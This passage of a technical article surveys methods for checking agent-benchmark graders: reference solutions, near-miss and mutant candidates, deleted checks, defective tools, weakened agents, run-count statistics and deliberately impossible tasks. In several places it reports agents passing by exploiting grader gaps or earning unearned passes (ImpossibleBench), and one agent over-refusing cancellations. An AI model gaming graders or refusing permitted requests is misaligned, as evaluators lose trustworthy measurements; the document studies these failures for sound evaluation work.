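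A broken task can also have a pass rate above zero, so an evaluator who looks only for zeros would miss it. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter name that the instructions didn't explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the software's published release notes.

Sometimes the task and the grader are both fine and the agent fails because it has too few turns. Liu and colleagues gave a model called GLM-5.3 flash 100 turns to write a circuit simulator, and the result handled none of the ten test circuits. With 200 turns, the model passed. On another task, doubling the turn limit made no difference. A solution script wouldn't have distinguished the two tasks, since it doesn't use the agent's turns.

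An agent with a 3% chance of passing each run would fail 100 runs in a row about 5% of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 100 straight failures are reasonable evidence that the grader would pass the agent on less than about 3% of runs. More runs can't rule out a grader that rejects everything, but running the reference solution is a quick check for one. If the solution fails, the evaluator should repair the task before drawing any conclusion about the agent. If it passes, the grader can accept at least one solution, though it might still reject the kind the agent would produce.

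### One correct path among many

Anthropic writes that a reference solution "proves that the task is solvable and verifies graders are correctly configured". A pass does prove that the task is solvable, at least on the system where the solution ran. But the claim about graders is too strong, because a pass shows only that the grader accepts one correct solution.

A reference solution can pass tests that fail other correct solutions, as SWE-bench Verified shows. Each of its tasks comes from a real change to a software project, with the developers' code as the reference solution and their tests as the grader. The developers wrote those tests to go with their code. In one task, the tests import a function by a name that the problem description never mentions, so a programmer who fixes the problem correctly but chooses another name fails. OpenAI's reviewers found tests that required such details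 in 35.5% of the 138 tasks they examined. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and then audited it too. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Automated review followed by a researcher's judgment identified 200 of the 731 public tasks as broken, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. Every task had a reference solution. Some tests checked too little and would pass incorrect work, but overly strict tests that reject correct work were again one of the main categories of fault. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation. The best models had by then reached 80.3% on the benchmark, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must be passing some of the broken ones.

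The best solution may also be one the task's author didn't think of. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task in τ²-bench on which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the expected one, but the grader marked it as a failure.

A solution script also starts on a clean machine and runs only the correct steps. An agent usually tries several things before it finds what works, and it might crash a service or fill the disk along the way. The correct steps could then fail for the agent even though they worked for the script. El Filali and Bedar list leftover files and exhausted disk space or memory among the hidden causes of misleading agent scores.

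The extreme case is a grader that accepts only the reference solution, as the character-by-character test for `larger` does. Such a grader would pass both simple controls on every task. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) catches such graders by adding other correct solutions. For 222 tasks, it includes 222 reference solutions and 1,344 valid variants. Of these variants, 840 differ only in presentation and 504 reach the goal by a different route or implementation.

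Yin and colleagues used correct and incorrect solutions to test graders written by 19 AI models. Every model's graders were better at rejecting invalid solutions than at accepting valid ones. Depending on the model, they accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. The models could test their graders before submitting them, but in some of the cases the researchers examined, they tried only solutions that shared the grader's mistaken assumptions. A person who writes a task, its grader and its reference solution can easily make the same mistake.

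## Damaged solutions and deleted checks as tests of the grader

Agents that fail a task have often done part of it, so a grader has to score almost-right attempts correctly. Reference solutions and idle agents don't test whether it does. Evaluators can test this by slightly damaging a correct solution and grading the result. They can also delete one of the grader's checks to see whether any of their controls would show that it is missing.

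Zhang and colleagues built Veritas, a system in which a language model writes graders for tasks that lack one. They wanted to compare its verdicts with those of the official graders of existing benchmarks. Because official graders can also be wrong, the team first used both methods to test them.

### Candidates made from one solution

Some benchmarks supply the reference solution as a list of actions. Zhang and colleagues automatically derived several candidate solutions from such a list and knew the correct verdict for each before running the grader.

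| Candidate | How it differs from the reference solution | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | No difference | Pass |
| No-op | Takes no action at all | Fail |
| Near-miss | Leaves out one step, or moves one value to a neighbouring one | Fail |
| Harmless variant | Adds something that changes nothing, such as an extra look-up | Pass |

A near-miss can look much like a success. In one banking task, a customer asks whether she qualifies for a rebate on her card's annual fee. The agent has to verify her identity, which leaves a record in the database. The team took a successful run and removed only the step that records the verification, so the customer still gives her date of birth in the conversation. The official grader correctly failed this copy. A grader that a model had written without Veritas's guidance passed the copy because it counted the date of birth as verification.

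### What a deleted check reveals

The team relied on a task's official verdicts only after the grader and the candidates had passed a series of gates:

1. The grader accepts the reference solution on the team's own machines.
2. The grader accepts some candidates and rejects others, which rules out one that always gives the same verdict.
3. When the team deletes one check from the grader, the verdict on at least one candidate changes.
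4. Whenever a verdict differs from the expected one, a person decides whether the grader or the candidate is at fault.
5. Three runs give the same verdicts.

If the reference solution fails on the team's machines, the team leaves the task out and doesn't count the failure as a grader defect, because the environment may have caused it. Gate 4 needs a human decision because a damaged solution can still be correct. On two command-line benchmarks, 75 of the 90 damaged candidates that passed were correct.

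Deleting a check tests the candidates. Suppose a grader for a flight booking checks only the flight number and the number of bags, and the customer wants one bag.

| Candidate | Both checks in place | Bag check deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Right flight, one bag | pass | pass |
| No booking | fail | fail |
| Wrong flight, one bag | fail | fail |
| Right flight, two bags | fail | pass |

With only the first three candidates, deleting the bag check changes no results, so the check could already be broken and every control would still give the expected result. Deleting the check does change the fourth candidate's result, so that candidate also shows that the check works. This is mutation testing with the grader as the program and the candidates as its test suite. Removing a required check can only make a grader more lenient, so the method can't test whether the grader is too strict.

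Yin and colleagues did this on a larger scale for VerifierBench. They made 1,410 changes to the official graders of 222 tasks, such as removing a check or making it always succeed, and each change altered the verdict on at least one candidate. The candidates also had to expose three useless graders: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything and one that accepts only the reference solution. They had already dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because the official graders were defective. These included all 37 tasks from the Terminal-Bench benchmark, 35 of which they dropped because the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passes.

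Without such a test, a check can be useless for a long time before anyone notices. In *Four Ways to Forge a Bundle My Own Verifier Calls Clean*, Hill (2026) disabled the 112 refusal checks in a verification program one at a time. For 75 of them, every existing test still passed.

### Near-misses on τ²-bench and SWE-bench

Zhang and colleagues ran their candidates on 146 airline and banking tasks from τ²-bench. The grader graded every candidate correctly on 89 tasks. On another 33, it rejected the no-op but accepted at least one near-miss, and it rejected an average of 53% of each task's near-misses. An agent that omits one required step or gets one value slightly wrong would therefore pass these 33 tasks about half the time.

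On the remaining 24 tasks, all in the airline section, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, so the no-op passes the database comparison. These 24 include the 23 tasks on which an idle agent gets full marks.

The no-ops and near-misses measure specificity. The grader caught about 87% of near-misses on average across the 122 tasks in which the reference solution changes the database. It made no errors on 89 of those tasks and many on each of the other 33, so an evaluator could not tell from the average alone which passes to distrust.

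The reference solutions and harmless variants measure the grader's sensitivity. Here the result looks better, since the grader rejected no harmless variant on any task. But these variants only add a look-up to the reference solution, so they can't show whether the grader would accept a different approach, such as the policy loophole that Claude Opus 4.5 found in a τ²-bench booking task.

For SWE-bench Verified, the candidates were the developers' own fix, an empty fix, and the developers' fix with one added line removed. The team tried 140 tasks. Of these, 138 passed all five gates, and the other two had verdicts that changed between runs. This is a good result, but the test was light because each task had at most one near-miss and no harmless variants. The evidence on sensitivity therefore comes entirely from the developers' own fix, which also passed the over-strict tests that OpenAI's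 reviewers found in about a third of the difficult tasks they examined.

Zhang and colleagues describe certification as necessary but not sufficient for a trustworthy verdict. Certification shows that the grader can tell apart the candidates they built, but an agent may produce something quite different.

More damage to the reference solutions exposes more faults in the graders. DeepSWE is another coding benchmark, with graders written by hand to accept any implementation that works. The team considered these the strongest official graders it examined. The team made incomplete copies of each reference fix by removing one section at a time, and on 36 of 106 tasks the grader gave full marks to at least one incomplete copy.

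### Wrong fixes that agents had submitted

Damaged reference solutions are artificial, but evaluators can also look for false passes among agents' real attempts. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) did this for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from the same source. The researchers had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task, then ran them on the developers' fix and on the agents' fixes that had passed the official tests. If an agent's fix behaved differently from the developers' fix, either the agent's fix or the new test might be wrong, so two of the researchers reviewed the case by hand.

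In one task, a function that fits a curve to data had to handle missing values. The official test used data with missing values in both columns. One agent's fix passed this test but stopped with an error when only one column had missing values, so it had not solved the problem.

Yu and colleagues found 36 tasks with tests that were too weak, 26 of them in SWE-bench Verified. On those 26 tasks, 92 of the 584 fixes that had passed were wrong. They also found that the program that reads the test results misread the names of some tests when the output ran over more than one line. Correcting the program exposed more wrong fixes that had passed. In all, 345 wrong fixes had passed, 169 in SWE-bench Verified and 176 in SWE-bench Lite.

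Careful human review had not prevented this. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified had passed a screening by 93 professional developers, who reviewed 1,699 tasks and discarded 68.3% of them, according to Zhang and colleagues.

The effect on scores was small. The leading agent on SWE-bench Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the second-place agent, and 11 of the 45 rankings changed. Errors of this size matter when comparing agents with close scores, but they would rarely change a judgment about whether an agent can do a kind of task at all.

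The method can also find weak tests only in tasks that at least one agent has passed, which at the time meant 81.6% of SWE-bench Verified. If every agent fails a dangerous capability evaluation, there are no passing attempts to compare with the reference solution, so evaluators have to write wrong answers themselves to test whether the grader would catch them.

### Faults chosen to be hard to find

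The result then depends on how good the artificial faults are. In *SWE-Mutation*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to make realistic ones. An agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 took the reference fix for each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and introduced a mistake of a kind that models often make. Each mutant had to run, differ from the reference only in files that the reference fix had touched, and fail at least one of the official tests that detect the original bug. The researchers then ran ten model-written test suites on the mutants and kept the ones that were hardest to detect. This left 1,664 mutants, and the same process produced another 972 for tasks in nine other programming languages.

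Every mutant fails an official test, so the set can't reveal gaps in SWE-bench's own graders. Sun and colleagues used it to evaluate tests written by AI models, which matters because more benchmark authors are letting models write their graders. Seven models each wrote a test suite from scratch for every task.

| Model that wrote the tests | Mutants made by fixed rules, share caught | Mutants made by the agent, share caught |
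|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.4% | 63.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| GLM-4.6 | 73.9% | 39.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 73.3% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.9% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 72.2% | 33.3% |
| GPT-oss-120B | 55.6% | 25.6% |
| Average | 71.0% | 39.8% |

Six of the seven models score almost equally well on mutants made by fixed rules, such as replacing one operator with another, but their scores range from 33% to 64% on the agent's mutants. Part of the drop comes from selection, because the researchers kept mutants that had escaped tests written by a model. Even so, the same test suites scored nearly twice as high on the simple mutants as on the difficult ones, so a mutation score means little unless the reader knows how the mutants were made.

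Authors can also raise a score by using the same mutants to improve the tests. *GameEngineBench* (2026) reports that its graders rejected 550 of 567 damaged reference solutions, or 97.0%. It treats this as an upper bound for new bugs, because its authors had already used the same mutants to find and fix weak tests. Faults specified by an outsider can give a much lower figure. *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites* (2026) describes a test suite that passed code its authors believed correct and failed code they believed broken, but caught only five of ten faults specified by a reader who had not designed its test cases. Three of the missed faults were in behaviour that no test case triggered, and the other two corrupted internal data that no check covered.

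### Inverted outputs in chip designs

Simple mutants can still expose serious gaps in a grader. Engineers describe computer chips in a specialised programming language and test a design with a testbench, a program that feeds signals into a simulated circuit and checks the output. Benchmarks that ask AI models to design circuits use testbenches as graders. In *GateTruth*, Bhadra (2026) set out to audit two of these benchmarks, RTLLM v2.0 and NVIDIA's CVDP.

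The audit program makes one change at a time to a reference design. It may shift the boundary of a comparison, invert a logical operation, or reverse the direction in which bits move. It may also reverse the signal that resets or enables part of the circuit, delete an assignment, make a register keep its old value, or invert an output.

Before making any mutants, the program checks that the unchanged design passes. Bhadra learned why this matters from an earlier version. When the hidden test data were missing, all 11 mutants of one design failed with the same set-up error, and the program counted each failure as a detected fault, so it reported a perfect score for a testbench that had not tested any of them.

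Forty-six of RTLLM's 50 designs passed this first check. One of the four that failed was a division circuit whose reference design gave the wrong answer to 123 divided by 123 in the simulator Bhadra used. The testbenches for the 46 designs caught 440 of 775 mutants, or 57%. The median catch rate per design was higher, at 74%, because small designs with few mutants had high catch rates. Among the third of designs with the most mutants, the median was 61%.

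Bhadra sets 95% as the minimum for a good testbench, and 33 of the 46 fell below it. Thirteen caught every mutant and three caught none. One of those three was tested on only one mutant, which is normally too few to judge by, but that mutant inverted the output of an adding circuit, so a testbench that misses it isn't checking the answer. Another was tested on ten mutants of the same type, so its score of zero shows only that it misses that type.

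The audit didn't remove equivalent mutants, so the scores of some of these testbenches may be too low. In Bhadra's own benchmark, 46 of 60 testbenches are above the minimum. All 60 were above it before corrections, which included restoring mutants that had been excluded without good reason.

CVDP could not be audited because Bhadra found no usable correct design in any of the 302 public entries examined. NVIDIA withholds the reference solutions so that models can't learn them in training, which means that only people with access to the solutions can check the graders this way.

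### When a stricter grader rejects correct work

Most of the faults in these audits are false passes. On Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional tasks, Zhang and colleagues had one AI model search the graders for defects and a second try to refute each finding. Of the 158 findings that survived, 91 were defects that made the grader too lenient and 29 were defects that made it too strict. As a control, they gave the searching model one grader written to be correct and another with a planted defect. It reported nothing in the first and found the defect in the second. However, the high share of false passes may partly reflect the search method, since it is easier to spoil a correct solution than to invent a different correct one.

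The obvious way to fix a lenient grader is to add checks or tighten existing ones, but each added check could also reject correct work. In a dangerous capability evaluation, missed successes could be worse than false passes, and a mutation score would not reveal them. Bhadra acknowledges that the audit didn't measure false rejections, because that would have required other correct designs or a formal specification for each task.

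A few studies measured both how often a grader passes faulty work and how often it rejects correct work. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of work on office documents, compared 128 of its grader's decisions with human judgments and found three false passes and three missed successes. The grader also detected 174 of 180 planted violations. These results suggest that a grader can catch most damage without rejecting much correct work, though the human check was small.

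In other cases, reducing one error would increase the other. MCP-Atlas uses an AI model as its judge, with instructions to accept numbers within 5% of the right value. Zhang and colleagues gave the judge answers that were 4% off, which should pass, and answers that were 6% off, which should fail. Out of 500 tasks, it wrongly failed the 4% answers on 100 and wrongly passed the 6% answers on 40. A lower tolerance would probably have prevented some of the wrong passes but caused more wrong failures. The judge also changed its verdict on 72 tasks when it was given identical input twice, which changing the tolerance would not fix.

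Adding checks made graders worse in one of the team's experiments. Veritas gives the model that writes a grader a library of rules for the subject, such as airline policy, and nine short principles, including one to check only what the task requires. The team measured how well the resulting graders agreed with the official ones on τ²-bench, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. With the full setup, agreement was 0.79. Without the principles, the model wrote more checks, its graders rejected more correct candidates, and agreement fell to 0.25. The same model reached 0.56 with neither the library nor the principles, so adding the library alone made its graders worse.

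But reducing one error doesn't always increase the other. On Terminal-Bench, the team added the same guidance to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running the same underlying model. The share of reference solutions that its graders accepted rose from 42% to 52%, and the share of damaged solutions they rejected rose from 79% to 94%. Some of this improvement came from producing a working grader more often, because a missing verdict counted as an error. The 52% acceptance rate is still very low, since the official graders accepted these reference solutions.

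Yin and colleagues found that changing the software around a model could reduce one kind of grading error while increasing the other, or reduce both. Moving Qwen3.7 Plus to OpenAI's Codex raised the share of invalid solutions that its graders rejected from 82.6% to 92.1%, but lowered the share of valid solutions that they accepted from 57.6% to 34.0%. Moving Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Code raised both shares.

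A similar problem may affect the detection rates of Sun and colleagues. DeepSeek-V3.1's tests caught 36.2% of the mutants, but they both failed on the original bug and passed on the correct fix for only 10.2% of tasks. The researchers' definition of detection rate counts tests that reject the correct fix, while TestSuiteBench's mutation score excludes such tests.

Many over-strict graders are easy to find. In the records that Yin and colleagues analysed for nine models, graders that rejected every candidate for their task accounted for between 88% and 96% of wrongly rejected solutions. Running one reference solution for each task would have exposed all of those graders. The remaining wrong rejections came from graders that accept some candidates, and finding those graders may require running correct solutions that differ from the reference.

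Yin and colleagues suggest two kinds of test for each condition in a grader. One changes something the task leaves open and should still pass, and the other breaks a single requirement and should fail. They haven't measured how well this works.

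## Faults planted in tools and in agents

A broken tool can cause a grader to give the wrong verdict even when the grader reads the final state of the environment correctly. Suppose an agent calls a tool to save a record, and the tool returns a success message but saves nothing. The agent did the right thing, but it will fail if the grader looks for the record. If the grader relies on the success message instead, the agent will pass even though it changed nothing.

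Researchers test the tools directly to find faults in them. They also plant faults in the agent to see whether its score falls when it loses an ability.

### Comparing a tool with its documentation

In *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) audited 34 tools from four benchmarks. For each tool in three of the benchmarks, a person or a language model turned the documentation into a "contract", a list of conditions that a program can test. The conditions cover when the tool should refuse to act, what it should change and what it should leave alone. The fourth benchmark had no program for testing such conditions, so they compared its code with the documentation by hand.

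The checking program starts a fresh copy of the environment, records its state, calls the tool and records the state again. It does this with inputs that meet every condition, inputs that break one, and sets of inputs that differ in a single value. It then compares the changes in state with the contract.

Benchmarks simplify real systems on purpose, so a tool that does less than its real counterpart isn't necessarily defective. Bellibatlu and colleagues treat a simplification as harmless only if the agent can read about it. A comment in the code doesn't count, because the agent never sees it.

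They define six classes of defect:

| Class | What goes wrong | Example from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | The tool returns a success message but doesn't make the change | A health-record tool that never writes to the record |
| Unenforced precondition | The tool acts when it should refuse | A phone-data tool that tops up a suspended line |
| Ignored argument | The tool accepts a value and doesn't use it | A car-rental tool that doesn't store the end time |
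| Partial effect | The tool makes some of the changes but not all | A flight-cancellation tool that doesn't free the seats |
| Invariant break | A permitted series of calls leads to a state that should be impossible | None found |
| Reset leak | Resetting the environment doesn't restore its starting state | None found |

One example of the method is its test of the phone-data tool in the telecom section of τ²-bench, where the agent works for a phone company. The tool adds data to a customer's line and bills for it. Its documentation includes the condition "Line status must be Active", so the contract requires the tool to return an error and change nothing if the line is inactive. The checking program found a customer with a suspended line and requested 40 GB for it. The tool added the data, put an $80 charge on a new draft bill and returned a success message. The code that should have refused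 the request was still in the file, but a programmer had disabled it.

The audit confirmed seven tool defects and a fault in one benchmark's graders. The researchers found seven of these eight problems by reading code and the other with a simple scan that doesn't run the tools. For these problems, the checking program mainly confirmed what they already suspected.

The most serious case was MedAgentBench, which tests agents on simulated health records. When an agent sends a change to a record, it receives the reply "POST request accepted and executed successfully", but no code makes the change. An agent that reread the record to check its work would find the old values. The benchmark's paper discloses this, but nothing the agent reads mentions it. The graders then use the reply as evidence that the record changed. Published success rates on these tasks, which range from 0% to 71.33% across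 12 models, therefore measure whether the agent sent the right request, which is probably most of the skill involved.

In AgentDojo, a benchmark for security in tool use, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change the environment don't match their documentation. One of the mismatches was a defect that nobody had suspected until a checking program found it. According to the documentation, a cancelled event should no longer appear in the calendar, but the tools that list events still return it.

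Another AgentDojo tool, which edits scheduled payments, could cause a missed success. If an agent uses it to stop a payment from recurring, the tool leaves the payment recurring but returns a message that the payment has changed. A grader that inspected the payment would fail an agent that had made the right call. The reference solutions for four tasks use this tool, but none of them changes that setting, so the defect may never have caused an agent to fail, and running those solutions would not have exposed it.

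### What the contract checker misses

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested the checking program by planting defects in tools. It raised 25 flags across the benchmark tools and a small set of practice tools, and every flag pointed to a planted defect. On the benchmark tools, however, it missed most of them:

| Planted defect | Number planted | Caught | Missed | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phantom effect | 7 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
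| Unenforced precondition | 7 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| Ignored argument | 21 | 4 | 12 | 5 |
| Partial effect | 8 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| Invariant break | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 51 | 11 | 33 | 7 |

In 29 of the 33 misses, the contract had a clause that covered the defect, but no test call made the tool behave differently. Some of these planted changes may have been harmless. Catching the rest would have required more varied test calls. Only two misses happened because the contract had no relevant clause.

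That number is low partly because the researchers had planted the kinds of defects that their contracts were designed to describe. They also ran a general-purpose mutation tool, which does not use the six classes, on the practice tools. It produced 229 changes in tool behaviour, and the checking program missed 225 of them. In 119 of these, the contract had no clause for the change.

The program can also raise false alarms, although none of the 25 flags was one. When the researchers gave it five harmless cases that looked like defects, it flagged two. In one of those two, the program gave a hotel-booking tool the same date in two formats. The tool correctly stored the same booking both times, but the program concluded that the tool was ignoring the date. A person therefore has to check each flag, and a tool with no flags may still be defective.

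### A grader that rewards the faulty tool

A defective tool affects scores only if an agent triggers the defect. The reference solutions never trigger the defect in the phone-data tool. They use the tool in 1,120 telecom tasks, always on an active line.

Bellibatlu and colleagues altered all 1,120 solutions to suspend the line just before the top-up and reactivate it just afterwards. They ran each altered solution twice, once with the faulty tool and once with a repaired tool that refuses to top up a suspended line. The benchmark's grader gave full marks to every run with the faulty tool and failed every run with the repaired one.

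An earlier version of the experiment left the line suspended at the end. This broke other requirements in 808 tasks, so they failed with either tool. The verdict depended on the repair only in the other 312 tasks.

The researchers call the 1,120 an existence result, not a frequency. It shows that the grader can reward the defect, but not how often a real agent would top up a suspended line. They fixed the number in advance by building one altered solution for every task that uses the tool. All the solutions make the same top-up call, so the result is closer to one finding repeated 1,120 times than to 1,120 separate findings. The altered solutions also follow a fixed list of steps, whereas an agent that received the repaired tool's error message might reactivate the line, try again and pass.

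### Weakening an agent on purpose

An evaluator can also make a mutant of the agent, for example by removing a tool or part of its instructions, and run the evaluation again. One run of each version is usually enough for an ordinary program, because the same input gives the same output, but an unchanged agent's score can vary between runs. If an agent had an even chance of passing each of 50 tasks, the difference in pass rate between two runs would have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. An evaluation detects a mutant only if the pass rate falls by more than chance would explain.

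Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, applied this rule to a customer-service agent. Yadav made seven mutants of the agent and ran them on 50 hand-written airline tasks from τ²-bench and 90 tasks that a language model had generated from the airline's policy. The original agent passed 50% of the hand-written tasks and 88% of the generated ones.

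A mutant counted as detected if its pass rate fell more than 10 points below the original's and a paired bootstrap ruled out chance as a likely explanation. The bootstrap pairs the original's and the mutant's results on each task, draws a random sample of these pairs, allowing repeats, and calculates the fall in that sample. The middle 95% of the falls from 2,000 such samples form an interval. If the interval includes zero, chance could plausibly account for the mutant's lower pass rate.

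| Change to the agent | Change in pass rate, hand-written tasks (points) | Change in pass rate, generated tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 24-hour cancellation rule | +6 | −4 |
| Reverse one policy condition | −6 | 0 |
| Remove the cancellation tool | +4 | −8 |
| Rename an input to one tool | −12 | −10 |
| Always transfer the customer to a human | +2 | −14 (detected) |
| Keep only the first 40% of the policy | −14 | −2 |
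| Keep only the last four turns of the conversation | +8 | +4 |

The generated tasks detected one of the seven mutants, and the hand-written tasks detected none. Two of the falls on the hand-written tasks were larger than 10 points, but their intervals included zero. Yadav ran each task only once per version, and the intervals for the hand-written tasks extended about 15 points in each direction. With a threshold of 15 points, neither set of airline tasks would have detected any mutants.

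More runs would not have solved the whole problem. A fault can lower the score only on tasks that it affects and that the original agent passed, so

largest possible fall = affected tasks that the original passed / all tasks

Seven of the 50 hand-written tasks involved the cancellation tool, and the original passed three of them. Removing the tool could therefore lower the score by at most 3/50, or 6 points, which is below the threshold. The mutant failed all three tasks but passed five more of the other tasks than the original, so its total rose from 25 to 27. The same thing happened when Yadav removed a tool from a retail agent. The mutant failed all six tasks that had depended on the tool, but its total rose from 20 to 21 out of 48.

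Yadav could trace which airline tasks five of the seven mutants affected. For four of these five, scores could fall by at most 10 points on either set of tasks.

The damage is much clearer when only the affected tasks are counted. Without the cancellation tool, the agent's pass rate fell by 43 points on the seven hand-written tasks and by 67 points on the 12 generated ones. Yadav added this analysis after seeing the main results, then ran the seven hand-written tasks three more times. The original agent passed 3 of its 21 attempts, all on the same task, and the mutant passed none, so the true fall on these tasks is probably closer to 14 points than to 43.

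Deleting the 24-hour cancellation rule raised the pass rate by 31 points on the 13 hand-written tasks it affected, because the original agent had been refusing too many requests. Since a deletion can improve performance, an evaluator who sees a score stay level after such a change can't assume that the test is insensitive.

The choice of grader also mattered for the one detected mutant, an agent that always transferred customers to a human. On the generated tasks, its score fell by 22 points when an AI judge read the conversations, but by only 7 points, too small to count, when the final database was checked. An agent that transfers the customer usually leaves the database as it was, so it can pass some tasks the same way the idle agent in τ-bench does.

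### How many runs a comparison needs

AgentAssay is a software package for checking whether a change has made an agent worse. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, gives a formula for the number of runs needed. If the original's pass rate is p and the mutant's is q, each version needs about

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The two constants allow a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing a real fall. For a fall from 90% to 80%, the formula gives 8.57 × 0.25 / 0.01, or 215 runs of each version. For a fall from 50% to 40%, it gives 420. Bhardwaj gives a round figure of 100 runs for a 10-point fall, but by this formula 100 is enough only if the original agent almost always passes. Far fewer runs are needed to detect a large fall, such as 19 for a fall from 50% to 10%, so an evaluator can learn more from a few runs by removing an essential ability than by making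 a subtle change.

AgentAssay can return "inconclusive" as well as pass or fail, because small samples often can't show whether an agent meets the required pass rate. Suppose an agent has to pass at least 85% of the time. If it passes 45 of 50 runs, its observed rate is 90%, but the 95% interval for its true rate goes down to about 79%, so the result is inconclusive. If it passes 180 of 200, the observed rate is still 90%, but the interval starts just above 85%, so the agent passes.

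AgentAssay has 12 kinds of mutation, which alter the agent's prompt, tools, model or context. For example, it can drop an instruction, add misleading text to a tool's description, switch to an older model or cut the input short. A mutation counts as detected if the verdict changes, if the pass rate changes by a set minimum and the difference is statistically significant, or if the agent's behaviour shifts measurably. The last condition doesn't require any loss of ability, since an agent could take more steps than before and still succeed just as often.

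Bhardwaj hasn't yet reported how many of these mutants the package detects, and describes experiments with planted faults as still in preparation. The paper's most striking figures come from a different comparison, in which pass/fail testing detected 0% of changes and "behavioural fingerprints" detected 86%. A fingerprint summarises features of a run, such as which tools the agent used, how many steps it took and what the run cost. The pass rate was 100% throughout this comparison, so there was no drop for pass/fail testing to detect. The 86% figure shows that fingerprints are sensitive to differences in behaviour, but it doesn't show whether either method would detect a lost ability.

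### Faults that tests don't trigger

Kahani and Bagherzadeh also counted changes in behaviour. In one of their measures, a test detected a mutant if at least two of its three runs differed from the original's usual run in whether the agent completed the task or in the sequence of tool calls and hand-overs. On this measure, three ordinary test suites detected 51%, 56% and 73% of 1,010 mutants. These rates are much higher than Yadav's, but a different sequence of steps was enough for detection even if the agent still completed the task. A fourth suite detected every mutant because the researchers counted only mutants that its tests could detect.

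The majority vote reduces the effect of randomness but doesn't remove it. If an unchanged agent departs from its usual behaviour in one run out of four, at least two of three runs will differ about 16% of the time. A suite with many tests has many chances to produce a false detection.

The 14 fault types affected hand-overs, tools, restrictions, and the agents and their instructions. The suites detected 71%, 86% and 100% of faults that removed an agent's access to a tool, but 11%, 26% and 73% of faults that left a tool available but made it return errors or malformed data, because many of their tests never used the faulty tool. Deleted restrictions were the hardest faults to detect, at 19% to 28%, because deleting a restriction doesn't stop the agent from doing anything it did before.

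Reading a test doesn't reliably show which faults it will trigger. In *REGATTA*, Luong and Sanyal (2026) planted 25 faults in the instructions of agents for banks, insurers and healthcare providers. One fault set a reporting threshold at $15,000 instead of the correct $10,000. An AI judge first read each test suite and predicted which faults the suite would expose, then judged the agent's actual responses.

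For faults that made an agent vulnerable to adversarial users, the judge predicted detection rates of 30% to 70%, depending on which model had written the tests, but the observed rates were 17% to 28%. When an agent's instructions left out a regulation, the tests exposed the fault at least 95% of the time. Luong and Sanyal later repeated the work on tests for US insurance with a newer model. Predictions and results agreed in 54% of cases, no better than the 55% expected by chance. Two rounds of actual runs agreed with each other in 92% of cases, so the predictions were wrong far more often than randomness in the agent could explain.

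REGATTA can't show which failures the planted faults caused. Luong and Sanyal put five faults into each agent at once and never ran the same agent without them, so some failures may have been ordinary mistakes or the result of several faults together. An audit also found that 7 of the 25 fault descriptions misstated the rule the agent was supposed to break.

### What a falling score shows

In a capability test, an evaluator might remove a tool that the tasks require. If the score stays the same, the test isn't measuring the ability to use that tool, provided that the original agent succeeded often enough for the score to fall and the evaluator did enough runs to detect the fall. Both conditions matter because, with Yadav's cancellation tool, the total score didn't fall even though the mutant failed every task that had depended on the tool.

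A score that does fall shows that the grader can register some successes, but not that it registers all of them. If the evaluation's error rates are the same for both versions of the agent, the formula for the observed pass rate gives

observed fall = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true fall

Suppose a grader never passes a wrong answer but rejects half of the correct ones, so its specificity is 1 and its sensitivity is 0.5. If removing a tool cuts the agent's true success rate from 60% to 20%, the observed rate falls from 30% to 10%. The test detects the lost ability even though the grader misses half of the successes both before and after the change. The evaluator can't calculate the grader's sensitivity from the observed fall without knowing the true fall.

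Removing a tool that every legitimate solution needs can give a more direct measure of false passes, since any passes that remain are false.

Weakening an agent to see whether its score drops is least useful when the agent already scores close to zero, as often happens when a developer wants to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. If the agent passes no tasks, its score can't fall, so weakening it can't show whether the test works. The evaluator could weaken a more capable agent instead, but that would check only the tasks that agent passes.

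## Impossible tasks and unearned passes

An evaluator can measure false passes by breaking a task on purpose so that no legitimate solution can pass. Any pass is then a false pass, and nobody has to read the attempt to decide whether the agent earned it. In the formula for the observed pass rate, the true rate is zero, which leaves

observed pass rate = 1 − specificity

The result depends on the agent as well as the grader. A grader with a serious gap will still record no passes if the agent never finds the gap, or finds it and doesn't use it.

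### Tests that contradict the instructions

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, broke tasks from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench (a set of self-contained programming problems), by having Claude Sonnet 4 alter each task's tests in two ways. The one-off variant changes the expected answer in a single test, so that, for example, `larger(7, 3)` would have to return 3 instead of 7. The conflicting variant keeps the original test and adds a copy with a different answer, so the same call would have to return both 7 and 3.

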